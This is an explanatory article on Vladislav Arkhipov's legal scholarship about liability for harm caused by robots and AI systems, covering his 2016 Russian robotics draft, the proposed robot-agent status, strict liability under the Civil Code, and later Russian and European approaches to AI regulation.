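# Vladislav Arkhipov on liability for harm caused by AI systems

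## Arkhipov, the 2016 robotics draft and the Russian law of harm

Vladislav Arkhipov is a Russian legal theorist and technology lawyer. In December 2016, Arkhipov and a colleague, Victor Naumov, wrote Russia's first draft law on robotics. The draft raised two questions that recur in Arkhipov's later work on the subject: who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm, and whether such a machine could hold rights and duties, as people and companies do.

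Arkhipov heads the Department for the Theory and History of State and Law at St Petersburg State University. According to the Digital Law Journal's profile *Vladislav Arkhipov*, he is also counsel at the St Petersburg office of the law firm Denuo, advises gaming and IT companies, and has directed the university's centre for information security and digital transformation since 2023. He sits on the commission that implements the Russian AI Ethics Code and on an advisory council of Roskomnadzor, the state body that protects personal data.

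Arkhipov studied the philosophy of law before turning to technology. In a 2025 interview with the law journal Zakon, *Our Practice Lacks a Link with Theory*, Arkhipov recalled entering the law faculty in 2001 and later writing a dissertation on Lon Fuller, an American philosopher who described law as the enterprise of bringing human conduct under general rules. Arkhipov sat in the library while fellow students already had jobs, and joined a law firm partly to prove capable of ordinary legal work. An interest in virtual worlds and computer games then grew into a practice. Arkhipov guessed that about 80% of legal practice needs no theory, and gave disputes over autopilot systems as an example of the rest, because a court may have to ask who counts as a subject in law.

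Arkhipov belongs to a St Petersburg school of legal theory that puts the legal subject, the one who can hold rights and duties, at the centre of law. This may help explain why the 2016 robotics draft contains so much about who can act in law and so little about technical safety.

### How the draft arose and what became of it

Grishin Robotics, a company that invests in robotics, commissioned the draft from the international law firm Dentons, where Naumov was a partner and Arkhipov was of counsel. Both also taught at St Petersburg State University. They published the full text with a commentary the next year as Arkhipov and Naumov (2017), *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*.

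They argued for regulating early because states had been late to regulate cars and aircraft, and Russia was making its rules for the Internet piecemeal. They pointed to a robotic arm that killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in 2015 and to a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, and said it would be too late to regulate once such cases became common. They conceded that the most complex computer-controlled machine tools hardly differ from robots in their sense of the word. But a machine tool stays inside a factory, which is closed off both physically and legally. The need for new law grows when similar devices spread into the rest of life, so the argument depends more on how many people the machines can hurt than on how intelligent they are.

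Arkhipov and Naumov were modest about the draft's status. They called it a starting point for scholarly and practical discussion and said that it made no claim to be ready for lawmaking in that form. They had deliberately chosen a simplified model, a set of amendments to the Civil Code, and were still revising it in 2017 while they worked on a separate robotics law. The plan they proposed had four stages:

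1. The state would adopt a general policy for Russian robotics, including its legal side.
2. Parliament would pass a basic law that classifies robots and sets out the rights and duties of manufacturers, sellers, possessors and users.
3. Parliament would amend the existing codes and sector laws as a package, from the Criminal Code to the law on road safety.
4. Ministries would adjust their own regulations, where the detailed procedures sit.

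The trade publication Australasian Lawyer went further, reporting in *A law firm has composed a draft law for Russia* that the government aimed to enact the draft early the next year. The authors' own article does not support that, and Dentons (2017), in a press release that September, credited the draft only with having started a discussion. Dentons described its 2017 Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence as building on its lawyers' work on the draft for Grishin Robotics.

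The draft seems never to have become law. *The AI Law in Russia*, a law firm's briefing on a bill published on 18 March 2026, calls that bill the first Russian act to go beyond separate questions of AI use. The bill is a different kind of text from the 2016 draft. Denuo, Arkhipov's present firm, reports that a Russian draft AI law covers only foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems, with at least one billion parameters, and excludes computer vision and specialised models. A claim over harm by an ordinary warehouse or delivery robot therefore still starts from the Civil Code.

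### Fault, and the source of increased danger

Liability for harm in Russian law generally depends on fault, but the burden of proof on fault favours the victim. Under Article 1064 of the Civil Code, as the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation has restated it, a person who harms someone's health or property must compensate the harm in full unless they prove that they were not at fault. If water from one flat floods the flat below, for example, the downstairs neighbour has to show the damage and where the water came from. The upstairs neighbour must then prove that he was not to blame, perhaps because a pipe burst without any carelessness on his part.

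Smith and Neznamov (2019), in *It's Not the Robot's Fault!*, a comparison of Russian and American law, describe fault as the wrongdoer's mental attitude to their own wrongful conduct and its consequences. They add that because civil liability exists mainly to compensate, the type of fault matters less than in other fields of law, and sometimes the law requires no fault at all. That exception matters a great deal for robots, because a machine may injure someone even when its maker, owner and user all took reasonable care.

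Arkhipov and Naumov built on the exception in Article 1079 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part Two*. It imposes strict liability for activities that are especially dangerous to others, which means that the person liable must compensate for harm even if they were not at fault. The Code's examples include vehicles, mechanisms, high-voltage electricity, atomic power, explosives, strong poisons and building work. These are usually called sources of increased danger.

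Car accidents are the everyday case. In July 2026 the Supreme Court (2026) ruled on the claims of a young woman who had lost all capacity for work after a 2019 collision in Chelyabinsk region, in which she was a passenger. The driver of the other car had overtaken on a bend, across a solid line. A criminal court had convicted him, so the parties disputed only lost earnings and the cost of treatment, not his fault. She could have claimed under Article 1079 even if neither driver had been at fault, because the possessors of colliding vehicles are jointly liable to third parties such as passengers, regardless of fault. The ordinary rule of fault applies to claims between the possessors themselves.

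Strict liability has limits:

- The possessor pays nothing if the harm came from force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control, or if the victim intended it.
- A court may reduce the sum, or refuse it, when the victim was grossly negligent and the possessor was not at fault. It may not refuse compensation entirely for harm to life or health.
- A court may also reduce what an individual has to pay in view of that person's means, unless the individual acted deliberately.
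- If someone steals the dangerous object, the thief answers for the harm. The possessor may have to answer as well if their own fault made the theft possible.

The person who pays is the possessor, who need not be the owner. English translations blur this, because they often use "owner" for the Russian word *vladelets*. The Code itself makes clear that a possessor may hold the object by ownership, by lease, under a written authority to drive a vehicle, or on some other lawful basis. A leasing company can thus own a car while its customer is the possessor. (In other legal systems the nearest term for the possessor is often "operator".)

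Identifying the possessor is not always simple, even for a car. In a case before the Supreme Court (2025), an uninsured husband driving a Toyota registered in his wife's name had crashed and damaged a company's Lexus. The lower courts ordered the wife to pay 1,893,300 roubles because they took her to be the lawful possessor. The Supreme Court set those rulings aside and sent the case back. It reasoned that property spouses acquire during marriage is presumed to be common, so either of them may lawfully possess it, and that registering a car with the traffic police does not register ownership. Identifying the possessor could be harder for a robot with a manufacturer, an owner, a lessee and a remote maintenance firm.

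Article 1079 does not list robots, but its list is open-ended and "mechanisms" is a broad word, so a court could treat a heavy mobile robot as a source of increased danger without a new law. It is much less obvious that a small household device would qualify, or a machine that is dangerous only because of how its software behaves. The 2016 draft would have added a test for such cases.

Victims can also seek compensation from the manufacturer. Smith and Neznamov note that Article 1095 imposes strict liability for defective products, as most American states do. Russian law also imposes liability without fault for harm caused by means of transport, which it lists among dangerous activities, while most American states do not apply the equivalent doctrine to ordinary motor vehicles.

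### The robot-agent

Strict liability assumes that the dangerous thing is property and that some person is responsible for it. The draft kept that approach for robots in general but gave some of them a special status.

Arkhipov and Naumov defined a robot as a device that can act, determine its actions and assess their consequences using information from its surroundings, without full human control. They expressly excluded programs that can do all this but are not part of a separate device intended for independent physical action, so the draft would not have covered a trading algorithm or a chatbot, however autonomous.

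A robot-agent is a robot that its owner has decided to use in civil commerce (buying, selling, hiring and the like) and whose design suits that use. It has property separate from its owner's and is liable for its obligations with that property. It can acquire rights and take on duties in its own name and, in cases the law specifies, take part in civil proceedings.

A robot becomes a robot-agent in two steps. First, the manufacturer registers the model, rather than each machine, in a single state register. Registration is voluntary in the sense that nobody has to make or sell robot-agents. The owner of a particular machine then publicly declares that it has begun to operate as a robot-agent. Until both steps are complete, the law treats the robot's actions as those of its possessor.

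If a courier company bought ten delivery robots of a registered model and made the declaration for one of them, that robot could contract in its own name to carry a parcel. It would answer for the contract with whatever property the company had set aside for it. The other nine would remain ordinary equipment. If the model were unregistered, the company could not do this alone, because only the manufacturer can register a model. Registering the model would not by itself make any machine a robot-agent.

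The status came with restrictions. The Russian government would decide which kinds of activity robot-agents could take part in. Owners and possessors could not alter the registered model, and if they did, they had to suspend the robot's activity until the register reflected the change. Every robot-agent needed an emergency function that let customers report a legal conflict the robot could not resolve. Legal relations with that customer would then pause until a human or a company stepped in. Only the owner could represent the robot in court hearings and dealings with the police.

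All this borrows from company law. A company cannot think or sign anything, but the law treats it as a person because that is useful. Lawyers call this a legal fiction. Arkhipov and Naumov said they had paid particular attention to this theory of the company while drafting, and they let the rules on a company's highest governing body apply by analogy to whoever controls the robot. They also acknowledged that the legal personality of robots was probably not yet a pressing practical question. The robot-agent was mainly a device for contracts, and the possessor was still liable under the draft for harm that such a robot caused as a dangerous object.

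### The European Parliament's electronic person

On 16 February 2017, about two months after Dentons produced the Russian draft, the European Parliament adopted a resolution with a similar idea, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution made recommendations to the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, so it created no rights or duties by itself.

The members worried about a gap in compensation. In their view, existing rules work when someone can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. The EU's 1985 product liability directive helps only if the injured person proves the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience might cause harm that nobody foresaw and that no manufacturing defect explains. The members acknowledged in the resolution that manufacturers, operators,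 owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Where a rule like Article 1079 applies, the gap is much narrower, because the victim does not have to trace the harm to anyone's mistake.

Most of the remedies that the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine concern money rather than legal personality. One was compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, which producers or owners would take out, much like car insurance. Motor insurance covers human acts and failures, but the members thought that a scheme for robots should take account of every potential responsibility in the chain.

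A compensation fund could supplement the insurance and pay victims where no cover existed. The members also wanted the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund. There could be one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot, and contributors could pay once, when the robot went on the market, or periodically during its life. Each robot would carry a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for damage to property.

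The last option in this list is the electronic person, a legal status that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would have "in the long run". They would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The status might also extend to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Elsewhere in the same resolution, the European Parliament noted that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human, not a robot. Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personhood alongside several less drastic options, and did not demand that robots become persons.

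The European electronic person and the robot-agent would both hold duties and be backed by a public register. The European idea grew out of compensation for damage, with contracts as a possible extension, while Arkhipov and Naumov began with a machine that trades. They went further in one respect, by drafting the articles of a statute instead of asking someone else to study the idea.

### Later texts

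Arkhipov's writing on these questions after the draft is spread over several years:

- **2017:** the article with Naumov that contains the draft, in the journal *SPIIRAS Proceedings*.
- **2017:** a second article on the law of robotics.
- **2021, 2022 and 2023:** further work on law and AI.
- **December 2025:** the interview with Zakon, in which Arkhipov, speaking alone, called AI only a way of processing information.

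## How owners, operators and developers would share liability

Arkhipov and Naumov put nearly all their rules on harm caused by a robot-agent into one article, 127.3, and a new paragraph at the end of Article 1079. These rules divide liability among the owner, the possessor (roughly, the operator) and the company that developed, made or serviced the robot.

### The liability clauses

Article 127.3 first limits the owner's and possessor's liability for a robot-agent's actions to the value of the property they have handed over to it. A company that gives its robot 300,000 roubles to trade with therefore risks only that amount, much as a shareholder risks only the price of the shares.

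The limit does not apply when the robot causes harm as property, in particular through an activity that is especially dangerous to others. The possessor is then fully liable under Article 1079, regardless of fault.

In either situation, the owner or possessor can avoid liability by proving that it arose from the actions of whoever developed, manufactured or serviced the robot-agent. That company is then liable, also regardless of fault, unless another law provides otherwise.

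Two further provisions help to identify who is liable. If it is impossible to establish who owns or possesses the robot, perhaps because of a technical failure, the law assigns that role to the last person or company known with certainty to have held it. If the robot's model is removed from the state register, the owner becomes liable to third parties from that moment, subject to the owner's contract with the possessor, so a leasing company could become liable for a robot it had never operated.

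The new paragraph of Article 1079 classifies a robot as a source of increased danger if its design, or the parameters of its information system, make its actions more likely to cause harm because a human cannot fully control it. Article 1079 would not apply when a robot-agent makes contracts in its own name. For other purposes of the article, a robot-agent is property, except that it can possess other robot-agents and is then strictly liable for harm from their dangerous activity.

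### A delivery robot with 300,000 roubles

In a hypothetical case, a leasing company owns a delivery robot of a registered model and has declared it a robot-agent. A courier company leases and operates the robot, so the courier company is its possessor. The courier company has set aside 300,000 roubles for the robot.

The robot agrees in its own name to deliver laboratory equipment and loses it, costing the customer 450,000 roubles. The customer can recover 300,000 roubles from the robot's property and bears the other 150,000. The result would be different if the robot had acted as the courier company's representative, because the customer's contract would then be with the company. Representation requires a public statement and an electronically signed entry in the robot's information system. Without these, the robot acts for itself and the limit applies.

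On another day the robot knocks down a pedestrian, whose treatment and lost earnings come to 1,200,000 roubles. If the robot counts as a source of increased danger, the courier company pays the whole sum, even if it did everything right, and the leasing company pays nothing.

Now suppose the courier company can prove that the developer's faulty software update caused the accident. The developer pays the 1,200,000 roubles, whether or not it was careless, and the courier company pays nothing.

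| What happens | Total loss | From the robot's property | From the courier company | From the developer | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks its contract | 450,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 150,000 |
| The robot injures a pedestrian | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty software causes the injury, and the courier company proves it | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,200,000 | 0 |

The draft sets no minimum for the robot's property, so the courier company could have given it 3,000 roubles instead of 300,000. A later law on robotics might have fixed a minimum, since Arkhipov and Naumov left further conditions for the status to that law. The draft is also unclear about who owns the property. One article gives the robot-agent property of its own, while Article 127.3 refers to property that still belongs to the owner or possessor. The natural reading is that there is a single fund, which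 the customer can claim against once.

The defence in the faulty-software case is more of a problem for victims. Article 1079 currently makes the possessor of a car pay the victim even if the manufacturer built the car badly, though the possessor can pursue the manufacturer later. Article 127.3 would let the possessor of a robot-agent send the victim to the developer instead, and the developer might be abroad or insolvent. The possessor of an ordinary robot would have no such defence, so a pedestrian hit by a robot-agent could be worse off than one hit by an ordinary robot.

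Manufacturers would have had a reason not to register their models, because registration would expose them to no-fault claims under Article 127.3. They are already strictly liable for defective products, but the new clause does not mention a defect and requires only that their actions caused the harm.

The rule about robots that possess other robots leaves a larger gap in liability. Suppose the courier company sets up a dispatcher robot-agent, gives it 300,000 roubles and lets it hold twenty delivery robots on lease. If one of them injures the pedestrian, the dispatcher is strictly liable as its possessor. On a literal reading, the pedestrian can recover only the dispatcher's 300,000 roubles, and 900,000 roubles of the loss goes unpaid. The government could have refused to permit robot-agents to do this kind of work, but the draft does not prohibit it.

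### When nobody can explain the accident

Often nobody will be able to show why a robot acted as it did. The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on the owner or possessor, who is liable unless they can prove that the cause lay with the developer, manufacturer or servicer. If nobody can establish what caused the pedestrian's accident, the courier company pays the 1,200,000 roubles. The customer whose delivery was lost still recovers no more than 300,000 roubles, even if the cause of the loss is never found.

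This helps the pedestrian, who does not have to understand the software, but it is harder on the courier company, which must prove something about a system that another company wrote. Smith and Neznamov point out that in American litigation each side can demand vast amounts of information from the other and from third parties. In Russia the exchange of evidence before a hearing is little more than a formality, and a party may hold its evidence back until a better moment. The courier company might never see the developer's test records. Arkhipov and Naumov list access to a robot's information systems among the subjects of their bill, but the articles they published contain no rule on it.

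Proof is harder if the developer was careful. Smith and Neznamov imagine a manufacturer that simulates billions of kilometres of driving but misses the particular sunlight in which its vehicle swerves into a truck. The manufacturer acted reasonably, even though the vehicle drove unreasonably. Under the draft, the developer of a robot-agent would be liable in such a case despite its care, provided that the possessor can trace the swerve to something the developer did. It is less clear who would be liable if a robot learns unsafe behaviour after delivery. The developer could argue that the robot learned it on the courier company's routes, while the company could blame the developer for building a machine that learns.

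Several systems may also be involved at once. Nikolay Arkhiereev, who chairs the commercial court of Bashkortostan, gives this as a reason why existing rules may not be enough. In *Civil Liability for Harm Caused by the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that courts can use the rules on sources of increased danger for now, but regards them as a temporary measure because AI systems act independently and unpredictably.

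### The danger test

Whether the pedestrian receives full compensation depends on whether the robot is a source of increased danger. If it is not, the draft does not make clear whether the courier company's liability is capped at 300,000 roubles or whether the ordinary rule of fault applies.

The test for this is weak because the draft defines a robot as acting without full human control, so every robot nearly meets half of the test by definition.

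The test requires slightly more than the definition, because full control must be impossible. On a strict reading, a robot that works without full control would not be dangerous if an operator could take over at any moment. But the test depends mainly on whether the robot increases the probability of harm, and the draft gives no baseline for that comparison. A delivery robot might be more dangerous than a parked trolley but less dangerous than a human courier on an electric scooter.

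The wording seems to come from the Supreme Court's 2010 guidance, which Kazantsev (2025) quotes in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm*. The guidance treats any activity as a source of increased danger if a person's inability to fully control it makes harm more likely. The draft's Russian pronoun for "it" is feminine, which fits the Court's word for "activity" but not the word for "robot", so the pronoun looks like a leftover from the Court's text.

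The Court was describing activities in general. A lack of full control helps to distinguish blasting or driving from harmless activities, but it is much less useful for distinguishing one robot from another. The Court's approach also lets a judge consider the circumstances, so the same machine could be dangerous on a crowded pavement and harmless in an empty warehouse. Arkhipov and Naumov look instead to the robot's design and information system, which stay the same in both places. This might have made it easier to predict whether a robot would be considered dangerous, but only if someone had specified which designs are dangerous.

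Smith and Neznamov suggested in 2019 that refining the Code's criteria for dangerous activities with such machines in mind could be a useful first step. The 2017 paragraph was an attempt at this, but it adds little to what a court could already do. Kazantsev agrees with other Russian scholars that treating every AI system as a source of increased danger would be wrong, because these systems range from robot vacuum cleaners to armed drones.

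### Programs without a body

Arkhipov and Naumov had some reason to leave out programs that are not part of a physical device. They cited the view that robotics is the first field to combine the problems of data processing with the possibility of physical harm. But they also cited a prediction that the difference between a robot and an AI agent would probably fade.

Many AI agents are now only software, and can place orders or move money. If the courier company moved the purchasing program from its robot to a server, and the program mistakenly ordered batteries for 450,000 roubles, the company could not limit its liability to 300,000 roubles, because there would be no robot-agent. That would be better for the supplier. But a stranger who lost money because of the program would have neither the special claim against a possessor nor the no-fault claim against a developer under Article 127.3.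 The stranger would have to rely on the general law, which usually requires fault. Arkhiereev mentions trade and banking as fields where AI errors could cause substantial losses of this kind.

Bakhteev (2024), in *The Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives a more basic reason to doubt the exclusion. Even a robot's autonomy lies in its software, so a legal assessment should look at how the system evaluates incoming information, not at its physical features. This seems right for contracts, where it makes no difference to the customer whether the program that accepted an order runs in a robot. It is less convincing for injuries, because a delivery robot could not break someone's leg without a body.

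Arkhipov and Naumov noted that remote and distributed information systems would need rules, but the published text does not say whether a program that makes a robot's decisions from a distant server is part of the robot.

Simply deleting the exclusion would not solve the problem. The danger test would then apply to software too. Since nobody fully controls an autonomous program, a court could exclude a spelling assistant from Article 1079 only by relying on the vague wording about the probability of harm.

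### Who should come first in line

Under the draft, the possessor is liable first for dangerous harm, and the developer pays only if the possessor can prove the cause. Kazantsev, who works for the Russian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, proposes a different order, which he calls subsidiary liability. A court would check seven kinds of participant in turn for intent or negligence. It would impose liability without fault only when it was objectively impossible to establish fault.

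The order in which the court would consider the parties depends on the risk. For AI that can threaten life and health, it would begin with the customer who commissioned the system, followed by the developer, the owner, the regulator, the supplier of information, the user and finally third parties. For low-risk AI, it would begin with the user. In the delivery example, the courier company, if it counts as the user, would therefore come first if the AI were low-risk but sixth if it could threaten life and health.

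Kazantsev argues that nobody will want to buy AI systems if the law presumes that owners are responsible, and that few people will want to develop them if it presumes that developers are. He gives no figures for either effect, and people in Russia buy cars even though the possessors of cars are strictly liable. Under Article 1079 the pedestrian can claim from the possessor without any inquiry into fault, but under Kazantsev's scheme the pedestrian would have to wait while a court examined up to seven parties. The scheme's main advantage over the 2017 draft is that it covers more. It includes software, because Kazantsev sorts systems by risk and not by whether they have a body, and it separates the company that ordered a system from the one that wrote it.

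Smith and Neznamov sketch another arrangement as one possibility among several. An ordinary user or a maintenance firm would pay only for its own carelessness or more serious fault. A developer or a commercial operator would also pay when the system performed unreasonably. Where the law required insurance, the insurer would initially pay for any harm.

Smith and Neznamov also use the example of a delivery robot. A jogger deliberately kicks it into the path of a cyclist, who is hurt. The developer and the operator owe nothing, because the robot worked properly. The insurer compensates the cyclist and then recovers the money from the jogger. Under the 2017 draft, the courier company, as operator, would probably have to pay the cyclist if the robot was a source of increased danger, because Article 127.3 excuses it only when the cause lies with the developer, manufacturer or servicer. The company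 would then have to pursue the jogger itself, even though it was not to blame.

### Insurance, and Russian law in late 2026

The 2017 draft has no insurance clause, and Arkhipov and Naumov do not discuss insurance in the article that contains the draft. Insurance would ease several of the difficulties above. The pedestrian's compensation would not depend on whether the courier company could pay, and an insurer could pay the victim first and argue with the developer about the cause later. Smith and Neznamov add that premiums based on risk would encourage manufacturers, owners and users to behave reasonably, and that insurance does not require the robot to be a person.

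Naumov returned to the subject in *Legal Aspects of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues, 2021), a report he co-led for the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. In a passage that Kazantsev quotes, the report recommends some immunity for developers, at least at first, together with compulsory liability insurance and the registration of AI systems. Arkhipov is not among the report's four leaders, so it is not evidence of his views.

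Russian law now requires insurance in one setting, the experimental legal regimes, which let companies try out digital innovations under special rules. Federal Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 amended the 2020 law that governs these regimes. According to an explanatory notice on the Odessky district government's website, each regime's programme must now contain provisions on liability insurance for participants that are companies or sole traders. Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025) dates the duty from 5 January 2025 and describes it as covering harm to the life, health or property of others. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence*, call compulsory insurance of this kind completely new to Russian law.

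The same amendments deal with accidents whose cause is unexplained. A commission reviews cases in which AI has caused harm within a regime. The law firm Zuykov reports that the amendments also widen the range of people who can be held responsible, and provide for records of the AI technologies in use and access to information about who is answerable. A courier company testing its robot in such a regime would therefore have to insure against the pedestrian's claim, and investigators would have better records to work from. Outside the regimes, insurance modelled on compulsory motor cover was still only a proposal by Arkhiereev in 2024.

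The general AI law of 2026 does not settle who is liable for harm. President Putin signed it on 26 July. Its opening clause, quoted by Kuznetsov (2026) in *Putin Signed a Law Laying the Legal Basis for AI in Russia*, limits it to the development, introduction and use of large foundation models. According to the Moskva news agency's summary, the bill's first-reading text defined such a model as a computer program. Parliament has therefore begun with the kind of software that the 2017 draft left out. Melnikova (2026), in *The State Duma Adopted a Law on Regulating AI Technologies*, reported that the law would take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027.

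The AI law that the State Duma adopted is a framework law. Kulikov and Kapranov (2026), in *The State Duma Adopted a Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a report in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, write that later rules will determine who is responsible for what robots do. They quote an IT expert, Roman Mezentsev, who wanted the law to specify whether the user, the company that deployed the AI or the developer of the foundation model pays when a model's false output causes damage. According to the law firm KKMP, an earlier bill from March 2026 did give separate lists of duties to the model's developer, the system's operator, the service's owner and the user, and would have counted a company building on someone else's model as an operator.

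Under current law, the delivery robot cannot make a contract in its own name, so the courier company owes the customer for the lost equipment, and its liability is not limited to the 300,000 roubles. The injured pedestrian can claim the full 1,200,000 roubles from the courier company if a court accepts that the robot is a source of increased danger. Proof that the developer's software was faulty would let the pedestrian sue the developer too, but it would not release the courier company.

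## Autonomy, danger and the need for a human decision

After the robotics draft, Arkhipov co-wrote two papers on ideas that liability rules depend on, though neither paper proposes a new rule. The 2021 paper is about when AI may make decisions that change people's legal position. The 2022 paper is about how the law should define AI and in what sense AI is dangerous.

### Decisions that change someone's rights

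Arkhipov, Naumov and Smirnova (2021) published *The limits of automatic decision-making based on artificial intelligence* in St Petersburg State University's law journal. Smirnova worked at Dentons, the firm that had produced the 2016 draft.

They used "legally significant decision" to mean an action that creates, changes or ends a legal relationship, and so alters someone's rights and duties. A traffic fine or a contract that a program concludes would be an example. They suspected that such decisions face the same basic limits in every field of law, because each one changes someone's legal status.

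For lawyers, they argue, the technology a machine uses matters less than the fact that it performs a task that used to require human thought. They take this view from Richard Susskind, a leading writer on AI and law, but add that the technology can still affect the legal problems. A neural network, which learns patterns from many examples, predicts what a decision should be from earlier decisions instead of reasoning from a rule to a conclusion. This is rather like learning a language by imitating native speakers, not by studying it at school.

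### Why a human has to take part

The authors call a limit "paradigmatic" if it comes from basic ideas about what law is. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Law regulates relations between subjects, who can hold rights and duties. Objects such as cars and parcels are only what those relations are about.
2. A subject needs reason and free will, and must be able to recognise others as subjects too.
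3. AI has no legal personality, so it is not a subject.
4. A legally significant decision therefore requires a human to take part.

The first two steps rest largely on the work of the legal theorist Andrey Polyakov. Arkhipov, Naumov and Smirnova also draw on Joshua Davis, who argues that AI observes the human world from outside and may be able to find means but not choose ends. In the tradition Davis describes, anyone who passes legal judgment must also be subject to the law. A computer that sentenced people for theft would not meet this requirement, even if its sentences were accurate, because it could not be sentenced itself.

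This argument does not depend on how capable the machines are. The authors are somewhat cautious about more practical doubts. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1974 that computers could not replace people, partly because computers have no bodies. But they note that Dreyfus also dismissed chess computers, long before one beat the world champion, and that his argument might look different if applied to neural networks.

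The last step is the weakest. If AI is not a subject, the law must attribute its decisions to someone who is, but it does not follow that this person must help make each decision. A vending machine sells drinks without anyone approving each sale, and the law treats the sales as its owner's.

The authors' own version of the principle is mild, requiring a human to take part in at least one stage. They accept that AI can help with decisions and that the legal paradigm could change, and they acknowledge that machines already issue some traffic fines. However, they do not specify which stage they mean. If installing the camera counts, the principle prohibits very little, but if an official has to look at every fine, it could prohibit systems already in use.

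According to a 2021 report by Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues, a person exercises their will when they start using the AI system. The report came from the same Moscow research institute that sponsored the paper. On this view, a courier company that switches on a delivery robot has already taken part in every agreement the robot later makes. Arkhipov's own answer may be different.

### Limits from values and from practice

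"Axiological" limits come from values that a legal system has formally adopted. The main example comes from a 2020 study in which the Council of Europe's committee on AI proposed that people should have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, to deal with a human instead, and to have a human review a decision made by AI. The committee derived these rights from human dignity and from physical and mental integrity, which the European Convention on Human Rights already protects. If a program rejected someone's application for a benefit, for instance, the applicant could insist that an official reconsider it.

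Such limits vary between countries. Arkhipov, Naumov and Smirnova note that the values of Russian law differ from European ones in some respects, and suggest Russian and Muslim law as subjects for further study. The European rights therefore illustrate how values can limit AI, but a Russian victim could not necessarily demand them.

"Pragmatic" limits come from the technology or from the legal material it has to process. One is what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the open texture of legal language, meaning that legal words clearly apply to some cases and may or may not apply to others. More computing power will not settle, for example, whether "mechanisms" in Article 1079 covers a robot vacuum cleaner.

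Another is what Arkhipov calls the semantic limits of law. Whoever applies the law must be able to distinguish real things from their imitations in the media. The authors cite a news story that illustrates this well, although they use it only as an example of inaccuracy in automatic fines. A facial recognition camera in China recorded a prominent businesswoman as jaywalking because her face was in an advertisement on a bus. The camera matched the face correctly but could not tell the advertisement from a pedestrian.

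Machine learning adds the risk of discrimination, because a system trained on biased data may repeat the bias. The authors also report the opposite view, that a well-designed system could be more transparent than a human official and make discrimination easier to detect. Pragmatic limits can change as technology improves. In 1987 Susskind advised using legal expert systems only in narrow fields with few sources, broad agreement among experts and little need for common sense. The authors think this advice needs revising for neural networks.

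### Who answers for a wrong decision

Arkhipov, Naumov and Smirnova expressly leave liability for such decisions out of their paper, as a possible subject for separate research. Arkhipov later supervised Fedoruk's dissertation in this area, *The Institute of Legal Responsibility* (2024), but its conclusions are Fedoruk's own.

The paper makes two points that bear on liability. It argues that an AI system cannot itself be responsible for a wrong decision, because legal responsibility presupposes a subject. It also argues that the less control humans have over a system, the stricter the requirements for testing and managing it should be. The paper calls for developers to document how a system reaches its decisions and suggests audits to check compliance. It does not say who should pay if the testing misses something.

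The need for a human decision does not settle who is liable, because a person's part in the decision matters mainly where liability depends on fault. Suppose a dispatcher at the courier company approves a route, and the robot injures a pedestrian on the way. If the robot is a source of increased danger, the company pays as its possessor, whether or not anyone approved the route.

In those cases, adding a human can shift the blame. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues describe how an Uber car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian at night. By the time of their report, Uber had faced no sanction, but the authorities were investigating the driver who was supposed to supervise the car. They accept that such a person may be liable if proper supervision would have prevented the harm. They also propose that liability should be proportional to control, and that a system's high autonomy should not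 reduce its developer's or manufacturer's liability. When nobody can obtain the system's operating data, they recommend interpreting the facts in the victim's favour. These proposals come much closer to a liability rule than anything in the 2021 paper.

### How the law should define AI

Russia's official definition of AI comes from the national AI strategy that President Putin approved in October 2019. It describes a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. Their results in specific tasks must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. The set includes communications infrastructure, software, and processes and services for handling data. A 2020 law on an AI experiment in Moscow adopted a similar definition.

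Arkhipov, Gracheva and colleagues (2022), in *Definition of Artificial Intelligence in the Context of the Russian Legal System*, criticised this wording. Minbaleev (2022), one of the five co-authors, later listed the main objections in an article of his own:

- Similarity to human cognition is a questionable basis for a definition.
- Other countries refer to human cognition in strategies and advisory documents, while their binding laws refer to specific techniques and results.
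- The definition does not explain what distinguishes the results of human intellectual activity.
- The related term "AI technologies" is circular, because the 2020 law defines them as technologies based on the use of AI.

The joint paper proposes a shorter definition, under which AI is an information system, as Russian law already defines the term, that can form algorithms for solving problems other than those its developers laid down. The definition expressly includes artificial neural networks.

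The official definition depends on how a system's results compare with a human's, while the shorter one depends on where the system's methods come from. A chess program whose developers wrote out every rule might be AI under the official definition, since it plays at least as well as a person, but it would not be AI under the shorter one. The shorter definition is somewhat at odds with the 2021 paper, in which Arkhipov and Naumov preferred to define AI by the tasks it performs.

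The shorter definition has its own problem. Developers often fix a neural network's settings after training, so it may form no new methods once it is in use. The definition expressly mentions neural networks, which suggests that it was meant to include such a network, but a court could read the rest of it as covering only systems that continue to learn.

In the same 2022 article, co-author Minbaleev departed from the joint wording by defining AI as a set of information technologies for solving problems that mostly require human-level intelligence. This definition again compares AI with humans.

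### Potential danger and strict liability

Arkhipov and colleagues identify three legally significant features of AI: it functions with complete or relative autonomy, it can find solutions even without a predetermined algorithm, and it is "inorganic". The last feature separates AI from people and animals, which can also act on their own and solve problems that nobody has prepared them for, as a guard dog does.

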